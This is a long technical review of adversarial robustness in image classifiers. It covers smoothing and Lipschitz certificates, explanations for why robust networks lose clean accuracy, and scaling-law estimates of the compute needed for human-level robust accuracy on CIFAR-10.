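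With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or 0.58. No change smaller than 0.58 in ℓ2 distance can alter the answer.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of certified networks, derives the formula from a limit on how fast the class probabilities can change once Φ⁻¹ has converted them. Moving the image by a distance r can change each converted probability by at most r/σ. In the example, that is at most 4 per unit of distance, so the gap between the two classes can shrink by at most 8 per unit. The gap starts at 4.65, so it can't close before a distance of 4.65/8, which is again 0.58.

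In practice nobody knows pA exactly. Hedayatnia and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is wrong. Estimating pA from samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA at that confidence is only 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 the radius can't exceed about 0.80.

### Why smoothing struggles with the ℓ∞ budget

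The images that the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows fill a 3,072-dimensional cube whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original image. A smoothing certificate covers a ball, which would need a radius of about 1.74 to contain the whole cube. That is three times the radius of 0.58 in the example, which is only enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.7/255.

More noise gives a larger radius but also obscures the image. Reaching a radius of 1.74 with 10,000 copies would require a noise standard deviation (σ) of at least 0.54, more than half the full brightness range, even if every copy got the same label. Keeping σ at 0.25 would require about four trillion copies per image, which is impractical.

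The problem grows with the size of the image, because the distance to a corner is ε times the square root of the number of brightness values. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so even at the smaller budget of 4/255, the corners are about 6.1 away. Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that the noise on nearly every value must grow with the square root of the number of values if an ℓ∞ guarantee is to work with any base classifier.

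These results limit what smoothing can certify, but they don't show that robust classifiers are impossible. A classifier could be right throughout the cube without being right throughout the ball, which contains far more images. Still, the practical effect is large. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 12.5 percent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, which is large enough to cover the 8/255 cube. SortNet certifies more than three times as many images at 8/255.

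### Smoothing results and diffusion denoisers

Smoothing works much better for ℓ2 budgets. Hedayatnia and colleagues compare certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several radii:

| Year | Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Original smoothing | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| 2019 | Smoothing with adversarial training | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.6% |
| 2022 | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6% | 57.0% | 42.8% |
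| 2025 | Diffusion denoiser, training on the worst noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came within a year of the original method, when researchers used adversarial training on the smoothed classifier. The 2025 result is no better than the 2019 result at a radius of 0.5, but it is seven points higher at 1.0. The 2025 method was tested on only 500 images, so its margin of error is about four points.

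A guarantee within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, because changes within that budget move an image by at most about 0.43. At that smaller budget, smoothing's certified accuracy of roughly 63 percent is close to the best result from certified training, 65.08 percent.

The original method needed a classifier trained on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided that training by using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier, and the denoiser can count as part of that classifier. DiffPure uses a similar idea but has no such proof. Using only existing models, Carlini and colleagues certified 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best.

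The denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and returns a picture unlike the ones the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that causes such damaging mistakes, using a step like those in PGD, and train the classifier on the results. With the same ImageNet classifier, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 68 to 74 percent, and at 1.0 from 59 to 64 percent. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure could be off by eight or nine points, and the six-point gain is uncertain.

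They tested so few images because each certificate requires thousands of runs through a denoiser with 552 million weights. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods but has lower certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Networks that cannot change their scores quickly

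A guarantee can also be built into a network's layers. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either, and it is called 1-Lipschitz. Suppose such a network's top score leads the second by M. Changing the image by an ℓ2 distance r moves the list of scores by at most r. In the worst case, this lowers the top score by r/√2 and raises the second by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 · r. The predicted class therefore can't change within a radius of M/√2. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is deterministic.

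A large gap between a classifier's top two scores is weak evidence of robustness unless the network also limits how fast those scores can change as the image changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network starts with a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to erase it. The 1-Lipschitz network does limit how fast its scores change, and its certified radius is about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change to the image can alter its prediction.

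To keep distances from growing, designers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made these networks much larger by adjusting the orthogonal matrices directly during training and replacing convolutions with simple shifts of the image's features. They compare the best earlier designs with their own at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, without generated images:

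| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SOC-20 | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| 2022 | CPL XL | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |

The gain is about two points a year. A larger LipNeXt trained with generated images reached 81.7 percent certified accuracy at this radius and 92.7 percent clean accuracy. But the radius is less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget. At 108/255, or 0.42, the same network's certified accuracy falls to 55.8 percent.

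These guarantees don't carry over to the ℓ∞ budget either. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet and reports that it kept only 21.0 percent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4 percent at a radius of 1. The best earlier network of this type reached 14.2 percent at the larger radius. Smoothing with a diffusion model reaches 64 percent at that radius, but Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. They also found that certified accuracy kept rising as they made LipNeXt wider. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, using 16 times as many weights raised it from 22.9 to 30.0 percent.

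The method can't use transformers unchanged, though they have recently worked best for adversarial training. Their attention step, which combines information from different parts of the image, has no limit on how fast its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Errors in the certificates

A mathematical guarantee about a network can fail in practice if the code that applies it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues, who found errors in the published code for GloRo, a certified defense of the 1-Lipschitz family. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

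A common source of error is the estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Many programs use a method that approaches the correct value from below, so stopping early makes the network seem less sensitive than it is. If the true constant is 2 and the program stops at 1.6, every certified radius is 25 percent too large. Rounding can also cause errors, and LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save computation. These faults are easier to deal with than a weak attack, because other researchers can check the program against the theorem. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and formally verified it.

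### Is certified training still improving?

At smaller ℓ∞ budgets, it is clearly possible to improve on plain interval bound propagation (IBP). In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain IBP certifies 55.99 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while their own method certifies 65.08 percent and raises clean accuracy from 67.49 to 79.21 percent. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, certified accuracy at 1/255 rises from 19.82 to 28.19 percent.

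The same ideas have helped little at 8/255. De Palma trained each network six times with and without a teacher. At 2/255 the teacher raised average certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 percent, a statistically significant gain. At 8/255 the averages were 34.89 and 35.05 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. He suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this budget, because SortNet does much better, but his experiments can't prove this.

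More training data can also raise certified accuracy, but each further gain takes more images than the last. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points. On that trend, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

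## Why are robust classifiers so much less accurate than ordinary ones?

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust model on RobustBench is about six points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and attacks lower the robust model's accuracy by another 20 points. Researchers disagree about the cause of these losses. Some blame a shortage of training images, or the way networks learn from them, in which case more research should reduce the losses. Others think that accuracy and robustness conflict, or that thousands of brightness values give an attacker too many ways to alter an image, in which case there may be a limit to how far the losses can shrink.

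### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers that propose a defense rarely report what an ordinary network would have scored. In July 2026 Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 robust models on RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Models | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against an ordinary network of similar design | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary classifier |
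|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Comparing robust models with ordinary models of similar design gives a better estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself, because many robust models use designs that were never the most accurate. The estimate is approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related one. Excluding those models reduces the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points and changes the other losses by half a point or less.

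Bunzel chose the ten most robust models by their AutoAttack scores, so the ten include MeanSparse models whose robust accuracy was lower under later attacks. Those attacks don't change the models' clean accuracy. The selection also leaves out models not on RobustBench, such as the larger transformer by Wu and colleagues, whose clean accuracy is only 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

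### Too little data

Learning to be robust may take more examples than learning to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for an artificial task with two classes. Each class has a center, a list of d numbers, and the second center is the first with every sign reversed. Each example is its class's center with independent bell-curve noise added to each number. The classifier has to learn the centers from examples.

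Suppose the center of a class is a list of 3,072 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and each example is the center plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. One number is weak evidence of the class, but across all of them the signal adds up while the noise mostly cancels. A linear classifier can therefore use a single training example as its list of weights and still be right almost every time on new examples.

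An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 can defeat this classifier. Each number adds 1 to the correct class's score on average, and the attacker can subtract 0.5 times the size of that number's weight. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise and have an average size of about 2.5, so the attacker subtracts about 1.26 per number, more than the number adds. Averaging 25 examples instead cancels most of the noise and shrinks the average size of the weights to about 1.02. The attacker can then subtract only 0.51 per number, and the classifier is nearly always right even under attack.

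Schmidt and colleagues showed that when one example is enough for 99 percent clean accuracy, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d. The square root of d is about 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. The formula omits a constant, so it gives the rate of growth, not the actual count. With far fewer examples than needed, no learning method can do much better than guessing.

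In the proof, the attacker has the same examples as the classifier. When examples are few, every number in the best estimate of the center is small, after allowing for uncertainty. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from members of one class and add it to members of the other without exceeding the budget. No classifier trained only on those examples can then tell the two classes apart. The same change works against all such classifiers, which may help explain why adversarial examples for one network so often fool another.

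Real networks show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that labeled every training image correctly under attack but only 47 percent of attacked test images. They also found that clean accuracy on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

The gains from the 500,000 extra photographs fit this explanation well, and theory suggests that their lack of human labels mattered little. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Alignment* that, for the same artificial task, on the order of √d unlabeled examples can make up the shortfall.

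A shortage of data explains the benefit of generated images less directly, because they helped even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images. Such a generator can't add information about the classes beyond what is in those images and any useful assumptions in its design. The original images must therefore have contained information that adversarial training had failed to extract, so part of the apparent shortage of data was a weakness in the method.

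The need for extra data also depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task, in which every number is exactly 1 or −1 and the noise flips some of them. One example is again enough for good clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs many more to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to 1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Rounding in a network's first layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Nobody has so far found a design that does for color photographs what rounding does for digits, but one might exist, so Schmidt and colleagues did not prove that CIFAR-10 is too small.

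### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which the most accurate classifier cannot be robust, even with unlimited data. Each example has one reliable feature, which is 1 or −1 and matches the correct class 95 percent of the time. It also has many weak features, each only very slightly correlated with the correct class.

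A classifier might have 10,000 independent weak features to use, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative class. Guessing from one of them is right about 51 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and guessing from it is right 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features because together they predict the class better than the reliable feature does.

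An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can lower the weak features' average in the positive class from 0.03 to −0.03, which is their average in the negative class. A classifier that uses only the weak features is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The reliable feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95 percent with or without an attack.

Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy on this task has at most 19 percent robust accuracy. In 5 percent of unaltered examples, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features disagree with it. A classifier that makes errors on only 1 percent of all examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so when the features disagree, its answer must match the weak ones at least four times in five. An attack makes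 the weak features wrong, so they disagree with the reliable feature in the 95 percent of examples where it is right. The classifier's answer still matches the weak features at least four times in five, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95 percent right, or 19 percent.

At 96 percent clean accuracy, the same calculation gives a maximum robust accuracy of 76 percent. Those figures resemble the scores of the best CIFAR-10 networks, but only by chance, because the 95 percent in the example was arbitrary.

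Tsipras and colleagues also trained real networks on different amounts of data. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, ordinary training overtook it. A shortage of data alone doesn't easily explain this, but the experiments used no more images than the standard training sets contain. In the later experiment by Wu and colleagues, generated images raised clean accuracy about as much as robust accuracy.

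People recognize photographs accurately and are rarely fooled by small changes, which is an obvious objection to the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile patterns that networks use. They added that even where a classifier could be both robust and perfectly accurate, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns and lose that part when training prevents their use.

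### Room between the classes

If a cat picture and a dog picture in the dataset were almost identical, no classifier could label both correctly under attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked for such pairs by finding, for each image, the closest image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any brightness value.

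In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 of the brightness range, or about 54 steps out of 255. The closest test and training images from different classes differ by 0.220. An attacker can move each image by 8 steps, so two images must be more than 16 steps apart to stay distinguishable, and every pair was at least three times that far apart. MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet gave similar results. So did SVHN after three faulty images were removed, although its margin was smaller. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap, because bell-curve noise can take any value and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong.

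Yang and colleagues proved that classes this far apart allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The classifier measures an image's distance to each class and picks the nearest. After an attack, a cat picture is at most 8 steps from the class of cats and at least 46 steps from any other class. They concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from current methods, not the images.

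Their classifier needs to know every possible picture of a cat, and with a limited sample it is not the same as picking the label of the nearest training image. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pictures from different classes may be closer than this among all possible photographs, but expect such pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets. (An attack might also change what a picture shows, which distances between unaltered images can't reveal.)

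A more basic difficulty is that a robust classifier may exist even though no one can learn it from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with a family of artificial tasks. In each task, a single input value reveals the label, so a simple algorithm always finds a classifier with 100 percent clean accuracy. A classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy also exists, but neither its existence nor the simple algorithm's success makes it learnable.

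Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93 percent accurate under attack on its training images but only 43.5 percent accurate on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6 to 52.3 percent. It did not help plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy went from 43.5 to 43.1 percent.

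More recent work suggests that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues identified training images that the network labels correctly but misclassifies after a change of less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they trained with weaker attacks on those images, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attacks on all the other images instead seriously reduced robustness. They used small networks, so it is unclear how much the best models would gain.

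### Fragile patterns that carry real information

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task are artificial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for similar features in real photographs. They define a feature as any quantity a program can compute from an image. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker within the budget can make it indicate a wrong one.

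The researchers took each training image, picked a label at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then relabeled the image to match, so a picture of a dog that looked unchanged might now be labeled a cat. Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The labels in this training set make no sense to a person. If the alterations were also meaningless, the new network should score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, but it scored 63.3 percent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for a network trained on the original images.

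In a stricter version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled horses. Networks trained on these images scored 43.7 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set and 64.4 percent on that of the reduced ImageNet. If they had learned what dogs look like, they would have called every dog in the test set a horse and scored close to zero. They had learned from the invisible alterations, and what they learned also applied to ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 percent in the first and 33.4 percent in the stricter one.

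Fragile patterns help an ordinary network classify images correctly, and adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops the network from using them. Reliance on these patterns also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns, so an attack that reverses those patterns fools them all.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues built some, which they call bugs, that fool one network but not four others of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Training on bugs gave only 11.3 percent clean accuracy with random labels and 7.8 percent with shifted labels, so they carry no usable information about the classes. Bugs are also more fragile than standard adversarial examples. Flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recoloring the altered image restored the correct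 label about 86 percent of the time for bugs, compared with under 5 percent for standard examples.

To estimate how common bugs are, they measured how much a successful attack on one network changed the other networks' answers. A value near 0 means that the others hardly reacted, and a value of 1 means that they reacted as if to a picture from another class. Against an ordinary network with a budget of 1/255, 64.3 percent of successful attacks scored below 0.1. At the usual budget of 8/255, only 0.2 percent did, which suggests that nearly all successful attacks of that size reverse real patterns.

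For an adversarially trained network, by contrast, 36.6 percent of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1, which makes them close to pure bugs. Removing a bug need not remove any useful information. The 0.1 cutoff is arbitrary, since Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and reversed patterns lie on a continuous scale, but the difference between the two networks is large.

Removing bugs alone doesn't make an ordinary network robust. A training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly removed many bugs, and raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. Under attacks of size 8/255, accuracy was still below 1 percent.

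Removing the fragile patterns from the training images is not enough either. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each image to keep mainly the features a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way kept 42.2 percent accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7 percent for one trained on the original photographs. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0 percent, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent under the same attack. They found that the network trained on the rebuilt images had gone back to using fragile patterns. Robust features seem to be partly made of fragile ones, so ordinary training can find the fragile ones again even in filtered images.

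### Thousands of dimensions

Other researchers have traced adversarial examples to the number of values in an image. Suppose inputs are lists of 3,072 numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A typical input lies about 55 units from the center, but if a classifier gets 1 percent of inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, wherever the errors are. More training data helps only by reducing the error rate, and this distance grows slowly as the error rate falls, reaching only 4.75 units at one error in a million.

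Arguments of this type imply a limit for every classifier, including human vision. Schmidt and colleagues objected to one of them because people easily recognize the images that fool networks. The assumption about the data is also doubtful, because photographs don't spread out evenly in all 3,072 directions.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, move the argument from the images to the classifier. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 percent confidence, and ask in how many directions this set extends. To sample it for the class "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it sees a cat. They repeat this from many starting points and calculate

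dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

with one variance for each independent direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10. If one of the ten variances is 100 and the others are 1, the result is only about 1.2.

Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure. The set of images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" has a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and nearly all of those images look like noise to a person. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's sets have a dimension of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. Its set of images for a string of random letters was about as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore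 and colleagues call the difference exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

A simplified calculation shows why every image is close to a class's set, and therefore exposed, when that set is large. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two random values averages 1/6, so two random images of 3,072 values each are at a squared distance of about 512. If a class's set extends without limit in d directions, moving within the set can remove the difference in those directions, which leaves a squared distance of (3,072 − d)/6. This is 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. Real sets have a limited extent, and in a simulation that allowed for this, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

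Salvatore and colleagues predicted from this that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and that these sets would be farther from a random image. Both predictions held for 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench's list of robust models, and again on ImageNet. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. The sets of the most robust networks still had an average dimension of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. In a few of their smallest sets, with dimensions between 80 and 140, samples that began as noise became recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

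These correlations don't show that high dimension causes the fragility. Robust networks are generally less confident, assigning the correct class only 60 to 70 percent confidence on ordinary test images, while ordinary networks often assign it 95 percent or more. A 90 percent threshold is therefore much harder for robust networks to reach, which could shrink their sets for a reason unrelated to geometry. The relationship is also loose. One network with 43.21 percent robust accuracy had sets with dimensions from 1,397 to 3,016, so a classifier can be far more robust than an ordinary one while its sets still extend in a large share of all directions.

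### Would more data or computing help?

A shortage of data is the most hopeful of these explanations, since more photographs should help, as should better ways of learning from existing ones. Robust classifiers may also need larger networks. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes a result in which halving the rate at which a classifier's output may change with its input doubles the number of weights it needs. That would fit the finding on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that larger networks helped most when trained on more images.

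If accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, the clean accuracy of robust networks should level off below that of ordinary ones, however much data and computing power researchers add. It hasn't leveled off yet, and the most robust networks have improved in both clean and robust accuracy since 2017. This doesn't rule out a conflict closer to the limit, because a network that is far from the best possible can improve in both. For a given network and training set, there is still a trade-off between the two, which TRADES adjusts.

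Comparing training and test images gives stronger evidence that a conflict between accuracy and robustness is not the main cause. Networks have kept more than 90 percent accuracy under attack on images they trained on, while labeling almost all of the unaltered versions correctly. This should not have been possible if the images themselves forced a choice between the two. Most of the loss appeared on new images, where a shortage of data or a poor learning method would show up.

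Fragile patterns would limit robust accuracy only if the sturdier ones were not enough to identify the picture. Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the fragile patterns reveal, but not how much information is left without them, so their results can't settle this. The 2026 geometric explanation sets no limit, since training can reduce the dimension of a network's sets, but it doesn't include an estimate of the data or computing needed to do so. Schmidt and colleagues give a rate at which the data needed grows, but for bell-curve data and with an unknown constant. Estimates of the data and computing needed for real photographs therefore have to come from scaling laws fitted to trained networks.

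## How much computing would it take to close the gap?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers fit the formula to many training runs of modest size, then use it to predict the result of a much larger one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which also set the current RobustBench record. They estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) of training, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record run.

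### Fitting the law

The team trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million generated images. Each network trained on almost every image only once, so a larger training set meant new images. The images came in seven levels of quality, measured by FID (lower is better). Most levels came from a single diffusion model run for different numbers of steps. Its images had an FID of 35.54 after 5 steps and 1.82 after 20. Two other generators reached 1.76 and 1.65. For three of the seven levels, the largest training set was 30 million images.

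The fitted law is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

L is the loss on the test images, combining clean and attacked performance as TRADES does. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the network being too small, and B′/D^β is the part that comes from having too few images. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

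Image quality enters through the other two constants:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Images statistically the same as real CIFAR-10 photographs would have an FID of 0 and a floor of 0.48, compared with 0.56 at an FID of 1.65. B′ is smaller for worse images, which means that adding more of them helps less. Quality therefore matters most in large training sets. Lowering the FID from 1.65 to 0 reduces the predicted loss by about 0.01 with 5 million images, 0.05 with 100 million, and 0.08 with an unlimited number.

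The record model has 366 million weights and processed 500 million images. At an FID of 1.65, the law gives it a predicted loss of 0.695, made up of 0.059 for the network, 0.075 for the data and 0.561 for the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, which gives 73.6 percent. The model scored 73.71 percent under AutoAttack. The line predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the model did slightly better than predicted. The floor makes up four fifths of the predicted loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it.

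To test the law, the team fitted most of the constants to 40 runs on the best images and the quality terms to three other sets. The fitted law accurately predicted the results for two sets the team had left out. It did poorly on the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, so the team also fitted a more complicated formula that worked for all seven sets.

### Smaller networks, more images

Training these networks takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 · N · D, where D counts pieces of text. Part of the difference comes from the attack. One adversarial training step takes as much computing as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with 3 for an ordinary step. This ninefold increase is somewhat less than the elevenfold increase a simpler count gives, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. The rest comes from the way a convolutional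 network reuses each weight at many positions in the image.

With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images. Under the law, it is best to increase both at nearly the same rate as computation grows, so with a hundred times the computation, the network should be about ten times as large and train on about ten times as many images. Earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. The 2023 record came from a network with 267 million weights, but under the law, the best network for the same amount of computation would have roughly 90 million weights and train on about three times as many images.

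Bartoldson and colleagues tried this with a network of 79 million weights. With the same amount of training computation as the 2023 model, it reached a robust accuracy of 71.59 percent, compared with 70.69 percent for the earlier model. It also needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7 percent.

By these results, about 0.9 points of the three-point gain in the record came from dividing the same computing budget better, and the other 2.1 points came with a budget about seven times as large.

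### What the law predicts

The published constants give the following accuracies under 40-step PGD, if each budget is divided in the best way between network size and images:

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Best images used in 2024 (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹ (the record run) | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²⁴ | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 81.0% | 86.7% |
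| 10²⁸ | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

With the images used in 2024, no amount of computation would raise accuracy to 84 percent. Perfect images would add 4.6 points with the same amount of computation as the record run. Getting that gain from computation alone would take about 190 times as much computation.

The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs assumes perfect images. For that budget, the law recommends training a network with nearly 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion different images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The same chips at the same speed could repeat the record run in a little over two minutes. The team concluded that meaningful progress needs more efficient training methods and better network designs, since larger runs alone would be impractical.

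### How reliable is the estimate?

The estimate depends heavily on the exact accuracy at which the scaling law levels off. With the published constants, that ceiling is 89.8 percent, so the law never reaches the estimated 90.46 percent that people scored on the attacked images in the team's small study. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, the law predicts accuracy about one percentage point below the ceiling, where the curve is almost flat.

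Each further step toward the ceiling takes far more computation. Halving the remaining distance requires about 18 times as many weights (2^(1/0.24)) and about 20 times as many images (2^(1/0.23)), which together take roughly 370 times the computation. With perfect images, going from 80 to 81 percent takes about 2.5 times the computation, but going from 88 to 89 percent takes about 1,200 times.

A small error in the floor therefore greatly changes the compute estimate. With a floor of 0.48, the law predicts 88.7 percent accuracy at 10³⁰ FLOPs. If the true floor were 0.47, reaching that accuracy would take about 10²⁸ FLOPs, and if it were 0.49, about 4 × 10³⁴. Moving between these two floors, a difference of 1.5 points of accuracy, changes the required compute by a factor of several million.

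Errors of this size are quite possible. The main fit left out small networks trained on very large sets of good images. When Bartoldson and colleagues included them, the floor rose to 0.49. The formula that handles all seven image sets has a floor of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at 86.8 percent, below the target.

The law is also extrapolated far beyond its data. The runs used to fit it cover about a thousandfold range of computation, and 10³⁰ FLOPs is about four billion times more than the largest of them used. None of the generators had an FID below 1.65, so the floor for perfect images is an extrapolation too. The evidence for a ceiling well below 100 percent is fairly good, since all the formulas that include a floor agree on it. The figure of 10³⁰ is much less certain and could be wrong by many powers of ten in either direction.

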